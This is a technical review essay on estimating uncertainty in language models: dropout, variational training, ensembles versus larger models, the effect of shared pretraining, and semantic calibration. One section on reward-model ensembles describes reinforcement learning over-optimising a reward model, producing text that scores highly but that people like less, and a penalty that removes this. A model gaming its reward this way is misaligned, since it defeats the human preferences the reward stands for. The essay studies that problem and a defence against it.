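Monte Carlo dropout relies on a network having been trained with dropout, and these models were not. Training with dropout teaches a network to predict with some of its units switched off, but switching off units in a network trained without it merely damages the network. The argument that the resulting variation approximates a posterior also no longer applies, because it requires the training loss to include dropout. Engineers can still turn on dropout during fine-tuning, where they often repeat a small dataset, as Liu and colleagues did. Dropout may also return to pretraining if developers start repeating their text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists tuned dropout among the proposed remedies for overfitting on repeated data.

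### Variational training for the price of ordinary training

Variational inference also needs only one training run, but for years nobody could make it work well on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, offer a direct reply to the cost premise. Their algorithm, IVON (improved variational online Newton), replaces Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. IVON keeps the average gradient g and an estimate h of the loss's curvature, which also determines how uncertain the weight is. Each training step goes as follows:

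1. Draw a set of weights θ from a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the gradient ĝ of the loss at θ on a batch of data.
3. Estimate the curvature for each weight as ĝ(θ − m)/σ².
4. Update the running averages g and h.
5. Subtract a multiple of (g + δm)/(h + δ) from m, and set σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)), where δ is the weight decay and λ is normally the number of training examples.

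The third step works because, if the loss has curvature k, the gradient at θ differs from the gradient at m by about k(θ − m). Multiplying by (θ − m)/σ² and averaging over many draws gives k, since (θ − m)² averages σ². As in the Laplace approximation, weights get small standard deviations in directions where the loss curves sharply.

Shen and colleagues trained three models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on 49.2 billion tokens, learning an approximate posterior over the weights. For the largest, with 773 million parameters, perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per token) was 12.6, compared with 13.0 under AdamW, the common variant of Adam. This lowered the log loss by about 0.03 nats per token. Training took almost the same amount of computation as with AdamW, so at least at this size, a developer can pretrain a language model with an approximate posterior without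 using much more computation.

Predicting with IVON's posterior requires several sampled networks, and averaging over them improved GPT-2's perplexity only when there were more than eight. Shen and colleagues call this extra computation a limitation and think it will be hard to remove. In their comparison of uncertainty estimates on image classifiers, averaging 64 samples from one IVON run gave a log loss of 0.219 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.288 for a conventional network and 0.198 for a deep ensemble of five. IVON removes most of the extra computation in training, but every answer still requires extra computation.

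### Comparisons at equal compute

Most early papers compared an ensemble with one of its own members, which had used a fraction of the compute. In a 2021 workshop talk, *Uncertainty Modeling from 50M to 1B*, Dustin Tran called this a problem with the whole field. Tran argued that the improvements would shrink considerably or vanish if researchers compared an ensemble of ten with a single model scaled up tenfold, and that they should ask how well a method could perform at each level of compute.

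A year later, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) made such a comparison in *Plex*, using large pretrained image models. They combined many measures of calibration, robustness and adaptation to new tasks into one reliability score. Their models had about 22, 87 and 325 million parameters, and each step up in size took roughly four times the compute. Adding members to an ensemble always helped, but a single model of the next size up tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones.

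Tran and colleagues concluded that ensembles had to use less compute. They used BatchEnsemble, in which all members share one large set of weights and each member rescales it with a few numbers of its own. It added little computation and consistently improved on a plain model. For images, it worked better when they used it in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Although they aimed to build ensembling into large models, they lacked the compute to repeat the pretraining for language, so they added BatchEnsemble to existing T5 models only during fine-tuning.

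### What pooling gains

Predicting when an ensemble should beat a larger model requires knowing how much pooling the members' predictions improves the loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this improvement the spread, and define it as the members' average loss minus the loss of their pooled prediction. The spread excludes errors that all the members share, because pooling cannot remove them.

The spread has a simple form if one pools by averaging log probabilities instead of probabilities. For S members, the geometric pool is

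q_G(y) = (1/Z) exp[(1/S) Σ_s log q_s(y)]

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms, the pool's loss on outcome y is log Z plus the members' average loss on y. The spread is therefore −log Z, whatever the outcome turns out to be, so it can serve as a measure of disagreement before anyone knows the right answer.

The two members from the earlier example predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The geometric mean for each outcome is √0.09 = 0.3, so Z = 0.6 and the spread is 0.511 nats. The members' losses are 0.105 and 2.303 nats, which average 1.204. The pooled prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.693, which is lower by the same 0.511. If the members agree exactly, Z = 1 and pooling does not reduce the loss.

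Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread in 72 sets of similarly sized public language models, including Pythia and Qwen, and in 35 settings of small character-level models they trained themselves. In each family, the spread fell with the number of parameters N as a power law, N^−γ, with γ between 0.08 and 0.20. Doubling the size of the members therefore reduces the spread by only 5% to 13%.

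The loss that a larger model can remove shrinks faster than the spread. The researchers fitted each family's loss with a fixed floor, for the unpredictability of text itself, plus a term that falls as a power of N. The exponents for that term ranged from 0.16 to 0.31, and each was larger than the same family's exponent for the spread. As models grow, the gain from doubling their size therefore declines faster than the gain from pooling two of them. If both laws continue to hold, ensembles should outperform single larger models beyond some size.

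### Where an ensemble should overtake a larger model

That size depends on what the ensemble is compared with. Suppose it has S members, each with N parameters and trained on D tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so there are two natural alternatives with the same training budget.

If no more text is available, the alternative to an ensemble of S models, each with N parameters and trained on D tokens, is one model with SN parameters trained on the same tokens. It takes the same compute as the ensemble to train and to make each prediction. If more text is available, a developer does better to enlarge the model and the dataset together, to √S·N parameters and √S·D tokens. This model takes as much compute to train as the ensemble but less to run. With four models in the ensemble, for example, it has 2N parameters instead of 4N.

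To find the crossover, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues start from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + aN^−α + bD^−β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Doubling the parameters with the same data lowers the loss by a(1 − 2^−α)N^−α. A pair of models gains a spread of ½cN^−γ, where c is a fitted constant and the ½ comes from a factor of 1 − 1/S. The pair wins if its spread is the larger of the two, which happens when

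N > [2(a/c)(1 − 2^−α)]^(1/(α − γ))

In the comparison with the rival trained on more data, both the size term and the data term shrink. If α = β and the models balance size and data optimally, the two terms are equal and the threshold becomes [4(a/c)(1 − 2^(−α/2))]^(1/(α − γ)).

The table illustrates this with invented values, α = 0.3 and γ = 0.15, and counts parameters in billions. It gives the size that each member of a pair must exceed.

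| a/c | Rival with twice the parameters, same data | Rival with 1.41 times the parameters and data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 billion | 3.1 billion |
| 4 | 15 billion | 21 billion |

Raising a/c by a third raises the threshold almost sevenfold, because the exponent 1/(α − γ) is 6.7. Small errors in the fitted constants therefore cause large errors in the predicted crossover.

The estimates from real models have the same problem. For Pythia with fixed data, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put the crossover between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For DataDecide, another open model family, they put it between 20 billion and 750 billion with equal training compute. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters fall inside the DataDecide range and far below the Pythia one. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty about E, so the true uncertainty is wider.

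In direct comparisons on ordinary text, most ensembles lost to the larger model, although the gap generally narrowed with size. The result could depend on which larger model was chosen. A pair of 371-million-parameter DataDecide models had a pooled loss of 0.5594 nats per byte. The pair beat a model about twice the size trained on the same amount of data, which had a loss of 0.5650, but tied at 0.5594 with a 598-million-parameter model that had more data and the same training budget. None of these models had finished its planned training schedule, so the comparison is rough. On specialised material such as chess games, music notation and chemical formulas, ensemble members disagreed several times as much as on ordinary text, and many ensembles beat the larger model.

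The premise that a larger model predicts better therefore holds for most language models tested so far on text like their training data. The scaling laws give a reason to expect this to change, but they do not reliably predict the size at which it would.

### When training text runs out

The larger model's advantage depends on having enough new text to train it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while web text grows by 3%. They asked what a developer should do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute, and simulated this setting by training on only 200 million tokens.

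The usual recipe of repeating the data and enlarging the model soon led to overfitting. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with a tuned number of repetitions. Much stronger weight decay, up to about 30 times the standard value, fixed this, and loss fell steadily with model size. The researchers compared recipes by extrapolating the loss of each one to infinite model size.

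| Recipe | Best loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Standard, one model | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter members | 3.34 |
| Unlimited number of members of unlimited size | 3.17 |

The last row also includes retuned settings for the members. Ensembles did better when their members were trained with more repetitions and less weight decay, so that each fitted the training data more closely than would be best for a model used alone. Three members with 300 million parameters each already beat the limit for a single model, so the advantage doesn't depend on extrapolating the ensembles to infinity. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found a similar advantage with 100 million tokens, where ensembles of four had losses 0.12 to 0.20 nats below those of correspondingly wider or deeper single models.

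Ensembles do well here because averaging the members partly cancels their separate overfitting, whereas a larger model has more capacity to memorise a fixed text. Kim and colleagues also saw the benefit when they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while one copy trained on all 73 billion tokens with the dataset's original settings averaged 39.2%.

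The researchers then distilled the ensemble into one model so that the whole ensemble no longer had to be run. They generated text with eight 300-million-parameter models and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the real data. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32, and the distilled model 3.36. The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain at an eighth of its size. A developer who deploys it and discards the ensemble's members keeps most of the improvement in prediction but can no longer measure how much the members disagree.

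*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) fits a scaling law that includes the number of ensemble members, using datasets of 25 to 400 million tokens. Its rule of thumb is that, for a dataset of U tokens, training two or more members is the best use of compute above about 14,000 × U^1.9 arithmetic operations. For 100 million tokens, this threshold is 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is roughly 7,000 times the compute needed to train one model of the conventional size, one parameter for every 20 tokens, for one pass over the same text (about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations).

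The threshold is probably still far off for the text collections used to train large commercial models. If the rule held for ten trillion tokens, far outside the range on which Baron and colleagues fitted it, a second ensemble member would be worth training only above 7 × 10²⁸ operations, more than 200,000 times GPT-3's pretraining. Ensembling is likely to become worthwhile sooner in fields where text is scarce, such as mathematics, from which Kim and colleagues drew their data.

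### Is the larger model's uncertainty as good?

Someone who wants an ensemble for its uncertainty estimates would need more than better predictions to choose a single larger model instead. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether single models can match those estimates. They used 137 existing image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and trained further networks to form ensembles of four or five.

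Abe and colleagues first tested whether ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar data. The members did disagree more, but they were also individually less confident. When the researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the disagreement was almost identical. In these tests, disagreement therefore added little information, beyond average uncertainty, about whether an image was unfamiliar. With exact Bayesian inference on a simpler problem, however, disagreement was higher on unfamiliar data even when average uncertainty was matched.

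They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network, a WideResNet, that performed equally well. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar images. The ensemble and the larger network also tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 on the same images, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one. Finally, they checked whether ensembles handle shifted data better than their results on familiar data would predict. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks in accuracy, log loss, Brier score and calibration.

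This is good evidence that a larger classifier can match an ensemble's pooled confidence. It is weaker evidence about compute, because the experiments matched the ensemble and the larger network on performance, not compute. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, and note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. They also suspect that many of their results occur because the classifiers were large enough to fit all their training data. Language models that see each text once do not fit it that closely, so the findings may not apply to them.

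Plex gives some reason to doubt this. Across the image models, lower pretraining loss correlated almost perfectly with a higher overall reliability score (−0.98), but less closely with the uncertainty part of that score (−0.76). On language tasks, size helped, but the choice of uncertainty method made more difference. A 250-million-parameter model with BatchEnsemble and a modified last layer was better calibrated on average than an unmodified model with 880 million parameters.

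Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on language models. They used a stronger model to approximate the true distribution of the next token, and measured how far smaller models' predictions were from it in each context. They then tested how well two signals predicted this error: the entropy of one model's prediction, and the spread of predictions across two or three models. The figures are the share of the variation in error that each signal explained (R²) for the largest models tested in each family.

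| Family | Entropy of one model | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| DataDecide | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Delphi | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Entropy did worse here, presumably because it also includes aleatoric uncertainty, but in the character-level models entropy beat the spread at every size. The comparison also leaves out a single model with the ensemble's whole budget, which is needed to test the original argument. Such a model would make smaller errors, but its entropy would still mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

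## Why models that share pretraining disagree too little

To measure the spread in language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues needed several separately pretrained models of each size, which few developers can afford at full scale. It is much cheaper to copy one pretrained model and fine-tune each copy separately. For GPT-3, supervised fine-tuning of five copies would have added less than 1% to the cost of training one model. Adapters also save storage, because all the copies can use the same frozen weights.

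Ensemble members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start out identical. They share whatever pretraining got wrong or left out, and a small fine-tuning dataset gives them few chances to diverge. They may all make the same mistake with the same confidence, and then measuring their disagreement does not reveal it.

### Reward models fine-tuned from one base model

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) was an early test of such copies. Reward models predict people's preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training one takes many human judgments. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about four years of full-time work, so active learning could save a lot of work.

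Gleave and Irving started from base models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For each ensemble member, they copied a base model, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a single number r, and fine-tuned all the weights on people's choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. The model's probability that a person prefers the first summary is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are its outputs for the first and second summaries. The members differed in the starting weights of the last layer and in their training data. For each comparison, a member had an even chance of skipping it or counting it twice.

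Gleave and Irving tested active learning on the 417-million-parameter ensemble, with up to 4,096 human labels available from a pool of 92,858 comparisons. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one to label. They tried picking the one with the least confident prediction, the one on which the members' probabilities varied most, and the one that a randomly chosen member scored highest. None of these rules produced a significantly more accurate model than picking at random. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues had found that a similar variance rule helped in about three quarters of the robot-control tasks and Atari games they tested.

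The selection rules might have been poor, or the comparisons might all have been about equally informative. To test the disagreement itself, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them. They trained ensembles on part of this artificial data and measured how far each prediction was from the known probabilities. The rank correlation between this error and the variance among the members' predictions was 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members, which accounts for only 13% of the variation. Larger models did slightly better, and randomly reweighting the data made no significant difference.

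The ensemble's pooled probabilities were still well calibrated, so they gave a good estimate of the overall error rate, even though disagreement between the models was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pretraining was the cause. Fine-tuned copies stay close to the pretrained weights, which lets them learn from few labels but also keeps them alike. They expected that several smaller, separately pretrained models might give better uncertainty estimates. They didn't build such an ensemble, so their experiment can't show how much of the weakness came from shared pretraining. They also extrapolated that thousands of copies might be enough, which seems unlikely. If the members' predictions are roughly Gaussian, the typical error of the estimated variance falls from 100% with three members to 22% with 42. An ensemble of 42 had therefore already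 removed most of the sampling noise, and the correlation was still low.

### How much disagreement shared training removes

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made the missing comparison with small models that read text one byte at a time. They trained a model for part of its planned run, made a copy, and trained the copy on the same remaining text in a different order. They then compared the spread of this pair with that of two models trained separately from the beginning. If b is the amount of training before the split and T is the total, the share of the spread lost is approximately

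0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

For a split halfway through, (0.5)^0.445 is 0.735, so the pair loses 63% of the spread. The last column below gives the computation that sharing saves when training two models.

| Training before the split | Spread lost | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 34% | 6% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 62.5% | 70% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 45% |

Sharing even the first eighth of training removes a third of the spread and saves little compute. The models' final weights are also more similar when the models split later. The correlation between the two models' weights was between 0.37 and 0.58, depending on model size, when they split after 0.5% of training, and between 0.94 and 0.97 when they split after 62.5%.

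The latest split in the experiment was at 62.5%, so the figure for 90% is an extrapolation and probably too low. At b = T the formula gives a loss of 86%, but two copies with no further training are identical and have no spread. The experiment also used only one original model and one independent comparison model at each size, and the largest models had 170 million parameters.

The researchers also froze a model after 62.5% of its training and trained two adapters on the remaining text. The spread between the adapters was two to four times smaller than between two fully trained branches from the same point. Since those branches kept about 30% of the spread between two independently trained models, the adapters kept roughly 8% to 15% of it. Even with their rank raised to half the network's width, the adapters had less than half the spread of full branches. The adapters also used different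 optimiser settings, so the low rank may not be the only cause.

These results support Gleave and Irving's suspicion, but they don't measure the effect in fine-tuned commercial models. Fine-tuning usually begins after nearly all the training is over, later than any split in the experiment, but it also changes the data and often the objective. Copies may disagree more about a new task than about text like their pretraining data. In 2026, Mühlematter and colleagues reported good diversity from adapter ensembles in classification, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that Mühlematter's team compared the adapters with fine-tuned networks that also shared their pretraining.

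The law is also relevant to SWAG, which samples networks from the end of a single training run. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that such methods will miss much of the disagreement between separate runs.

### Forcing the copies to differ

If copies are too much alike, a developer can add a term to the training loss that makes them differ more. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for reward models in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. They were trying to prevent overoptimisation, in which reinforcement learning raises the reward model's score by producing text that people like less. They subtracted the standard deviation of several adapters' scores from the reward, so that training would avoid text on which the adapters disagreed.

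Adapters that differed only in their random starting weights gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, which the researchers attributed to a lack of diversity. They therefore stacked the adapters' θ_A matrices on top of one another and rewarded a high ratio of the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For example, if two rank-1 adapters each have a θ_A of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the two matrices are identical (singular values 1.41 and 0) and 1.41 when they are perpendicular (singular values 1 and 1).

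The term hardly changed calibration. With five adapters, the expected calibration error went from 0.480 to 0.481 on a small model and from 0.496 to 0.485 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It did help detect text unlike the training data. Without the term, uncertainty rose quickly at the start of reinforcement learning, which made good text hard to tell from the over-optimised text that came later. Adding it made uncertainty rise gradually throughout. In the summarisation test, subtracting the resulting uncertainty from the reward eliminated the over-optimisation.

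Adapters with different weights can still make the same mistakes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues directly rewarded differences in predictions, using pairs of byte-level models that shared the first 62.5% of training. The reward multiplied the spread between predictions by 2.3 to 2.7, but it also made the individual models worse. Across four model sizes, the rise in the members' average loss offset 93% to 106% of the added spread, so the pooled predictions were almost no better than before. Pairs trained separately from the start still had more spread and a lower pooled loss.

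Forcing models to differ may still help flag strange inputs, as it did for Zhai and colleagues, but it is a poor substitute for separate training when the aim is to find out what the original model failed to learn. Zhai and colleagues mention a more direct remedy. Eisenstein and colleagues proposed in 2023 to pretrain each model with a different random seed, though this again requires several pretraining runs.

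### Errors that every member shares

Separate pretraining does not solve the whole problem either, because the spread still leaves out errors that all the members share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues express this by dividing the part of the loss that a perfect predictor would avoid:

average member loss − floor = spread + (pooled loss − floor)

The floor is the loss of a perfect predictor. They call the spread the visible part of epistemic uncertainty and the last term the invisible part.

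Eight separately trained Pythia models with 405 million parameters each had an average loss of 0.588 nats per byte. Pooling their predictions lowered the loss to 0.562, and this drop of 0.026 reflects how much the models disagreed. Assuming the lowest achievable loss is 0.334, the models' avoidable loss averaged 0.254, and disagreement accounted for 10% of it. Correcting for the limited number of models raises this share to 12%. Across all the separately trained public ensembles, the corrected share was between 5% and 15%.

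Disagreement between models can fail to reveal an error when a pattern is too complicated for networks of their size, when their shared training data lacks a fact, or when the training procedure consistently fails to find a good solution. An exact Bayesian posterior would also be limited by the size of the network, because it assigns probabilities to the weights of one architecture and so excludes any predictor that architecture cannot represent.

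Combining this with the effect of shared pretraining gives a rough estimate. If an adapter ensemble kept 8% to 15% of an independent ensemble's spread, as in the byte-level experiment, it would show only about 1% to 2% of the epistemic uncertainty in a model like the 405-million-parameter Pythia.

### Does the visible share grow with size?

The invisible part and the spread both shrink as models grow, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that the invisible part shrinks faster. For Pythia, the invisible part falls as N^−0.285, where N is the number of parameters, so making the model ten times larger cuts it by about 48%. The same increase cuts the spread by 27% to 37%, because its exponent is between 0.138 and 0.200, depending on whether the fit includes the two smallest models. The invisible part had the larger exponent in all six model series they fitted.

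This comparison depends on the floor, which nobody knows. The researchers' best estimate was 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is the lowest loss any model achieved in their tests. The table shows what different floors imply for Delphi, an open family with three separately trained models at each size.

| Assumed floor (nats per byte) | Visible share, 447 million parameters | Visible share, 9.7 billion parameters |
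|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The same measurements show the visible share rising by half, rising slightly or falling, depending on the floor. The trend reverses at a floor of about 0.20 for Delphi and between 0.14 and 0.20 for the other public families. A floor that low would mean text is far more predictable than the best current models' performance suggests. The researchers also estimated the share without a floor, by measuring how far each model's predictions were from those of a much stronger model. The share again rose overall in all five families.

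The share may therefore rise, but its size is uncertain. Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, the central estimates for the public families are 17% to 33%, and the range of floors widens this to 10% to 42%. Even at 42%, an ensemble of separately pretrained models would miss more than half of its members' epistemic uncertainty.

### Disagreement that disappears by averaging

Some of the fall in disagreement with size may have nothing to do with learning. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, begins with a case where this is provable. Suppose a researcher trains many networks, divides them into groups of M, and treats each group's pooled prediction as the prediction of one member. The disagreement among all the networks then splits into two parts:

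total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

As M grows, every group's average prediction approaches the average over all the networks that training could produce, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero.

Suppose training is equally likely to produce a network that predicts (0.9, 0.1) and one that predicts (0.1, 0.9). With one network per group, the expected disagreement between many groups is 0.368 nats. With two per group, half the groups contain one network of each kind and predict (0.5, 0.5), so the disagreement between groups falls to 0.184. With four per group, it is 0.087. The individual networks disagree as much as before, but the group averages show less of that disagreement as the groups get larger.

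Kirsch confirmed the effect with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, they disagreed less with one another about photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. Their disagreement also became a slightly worse way to distinguish those photographs from familiar ones.

Kirsch conjectures that a single wide network may work like an implicit ensemble, because its layers sum the outputs of many units. These units may differ, but the network's output would already be an average. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. In the tests, the ten small digit classifiers in each ensemble disagreed less as they became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same.

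Kirsch also trained masks that selected ten different sub-networks from one wide digit classifier. The sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks did. This is weak evidence of hidden diversity, because the training explicitly rewarded differences between the masks. Kirsch says the experiments do not prove that implicit ensembling is the cause.

The smaller disagreement was sometimes at least as useful. Kirsch measured how well it separated handwritten digits from pictures of clothing. Making the networks 128 times wider reduced the average difference in disagreement between the two kinds of picture from 0.188 to 0.100, but the AUROC, which depends only on how the values are ordered, rose slightly from 0.824 to 0.848. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who used similar networks in 2024, saw the same on digits but found that detection on CIFAR-10 became much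 worse as the networks got wider.

### More knowledge or a weaker signal

Disagreement does not always shrink as networks grow. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured it with several Bayesian and ensemble methods. In vision transformers with Monte Carlo dropout, it fell slowly with size, with exponents below 0.2. In a preliminary experiment with IVON on ResNets, an older design of image classifier, disagreement rose with size, but it did not rise with dropout on the same architectures. Because the trend depends on the method, it can't directly measure how much the networks have learned.

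Their experiments on dataset size support the same conclusion. Disagreement usually fell as a power law when they added training data, as one would expect if it measured ignorance. But when they trained ResNets with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss and used dropout to measure disagreement, it rose with more data. They suggest that flat regions contain a wider variety of functions, so the dropout samples differ more.

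Rosso and colleagues conclude that even large datasets typically leave a non-negligible amount of epistemic uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues object that the power laws behind this conclusion describe only the visible part of that uncertainty. If so, the conclusion still holds, because the invisible part adds to the total, but the power laws can't be used to calculate when a model has learned enough.

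Some of the fall in disagreement between separately pretrained language models does seem to reflect learning. Larger models have lower loss, and in Pythia the disagreement fell faster on tokens that are easy to predict than on difficult ones. Models that share training allow a clearer test. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the loss and spread of two pairs of 2.8-million-parameter models, one trained separately and the other split after 62.5% of training. The average loss was 1.542 bits per byte in both pairs, but the spread was 0.030 in the separate pair and 0.007 in the pair that split late. Since both pairs predicted equally well, the lower disagreement in this case did not reflect any additional knowledge.

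Rosso and colleagues found a possible example in Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft. They gave it an adapter with an approximate posterior over the adapter's weights, then fine-tuned it on increasing amounts of data from two question datasets. The measured uncertainties stayed flat however much data they used. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data being tiny compared with the pretraining data. The model may have had little left to learn from those datasets, or the posterior may have been too narrow to reflect what the model was learning. Distinguishing these explanations requires checking whether the model's errors fell as the data increased and whether it was more uncertain on the questions it got wrong.

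## Token probabilities as confidence

If fine-tuned copies of a model disagree too little to measure uncertainty, an alternative is to use the model's own token probabilities. The software already computes them to choose each token, so using them requires no second network and almost no extra computation. In base models they are often well calibrated, although nobody trains base models specifically for calibration.

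The early evidence came from multiple-choice questions, where a single token such as "B" is the whole answer. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The larger models were well calibrated when the questions were suitably formatted, with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave an expected calibration error of 0.007 for the base model on part of MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions.

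### Why log loss produces calibration

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a large group of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Scored only on whether the top answer is right, the model has an average log loss of 0.696 nats. Lowering the probability to 0.6 on all of these questions would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining minimises log loss, so it would tend to move the probability from 0.7 towards 0.6.

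The same reasoning applies at any level of confidence. Let c be the confidence in the top answer and a the share of such answers that are right. Multiply the odds of the top answer by e^τ, where a negative τ lowers the confidence and a positive τ raises it. The average log loss changes by

log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − aτ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a. If the model is overconfident, c is larger than a and a small decrease in confidence lowers the loss, while if it is underconfident, a small increase does. When c = a, the slope is zero, and because the expression is convex in τ, no change in τ lowers the loss. In the example, the best τ is −0.44, which lowers the loss by 0.023 nats.

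This argument uses no prior, posterior or second network, but it assumes that training finds the improvement and that the improvement carries over to new data. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied were also trained to minimise log loss, yet they were overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between such classifiers and language models to training practice. Engineers who train classifiers care about the error rate and often continue while the loss on held-out data rises, whereas those who train language models watch that loss and stop before it rises.

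### From tokens to meanings

Most questions put to a language model are not multiple choice, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris" with probability 0.35, "It's Paris" with probability 0.2 and "The capital of France is Paris" with probability 0.15. Its probability for the answer Paris is the sum of these, 0.7, which is twice the probability of the most likely wording.

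Nakkiran and colleagues, who work at Apple, estimate this total by sampling. They put the same question to the model many times at temperature 1, so that each answer appears as often as the model's own probabilities imply, and group the answers by meaning. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the model's prediction is Paris and its semantic confidence is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the most common meaning is right. (Semantic entropy, a related measure, uses the whole distribution over meanings instead of the largest share.)

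Pretraining never computes this confidence, so it is not obvious why the confidence should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a three-step explanation and prove one of the steps in full.

The proved step is that semantic calibration is equivalent to a kind of optimality. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind would lower its log loss. Each such adjustment multiplies the probabilities of all wordings of the top answer by the same factor, which depends only on the semantic confidence. The slope calculation above shows why. The adjustment doesn't change the relative probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris", so only the total probability of Paris affects the change in loss. The proof works for any way of grouping answers, and a more general version shows that a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to optimal in this sense.

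They then assume that after pretraining, there is almost nothing to gain from any adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. In 2024, Błasiok and colleagues proved that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from them. This makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it, because pretraining does not find an exact minimum. The assumption also has to hold on each test dataset separately, because a model can be optimal on average over its training text and still be miscalibrated on trivia.

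The remaining step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to lower its confidence in Paris it has to change its next-token probabilities from the first word onwards. For each possible next token, let g be the probability that the finished answer will mean Paris if the model writes that token. The adjustment multiplies the token's probability by

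1 − g + g·e^τ

and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. To move Paris from 0.7 to 0.6, the probability of starting with "Paris" (g = 1) falls by 14% and that of starting with "Lyon" (g = 0) rises by a third. The probability of starting with "The" stays the same if that word reveals nothing about the answer (g = 0.7).

The model therefore needs an estimate of g, even before it has written anything. It must estimate how likely it is to give each answer, but it does not need to identify the right one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, a small circuit on top of the model could compute the adjusted probabilities. This shows that the adjustment is simple to represent, but not that training would learn it.

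### Tests on base models

The explanation implies that base models should be calibrated on questions where they can predict their own answer in advance. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on a different objective, or when the model must work through a problem before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that others had already made versions of these predictions, so their experiments test an explanation of partly known facts.

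They ran more than 650 experiments on open models, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level maths problems (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or with step-by-step reasoning. They drew 50 answers per question, which gives a confidence of 0.7 a standard error of about 0.06, compared with 0.14 for the ten draws in the Paris example.

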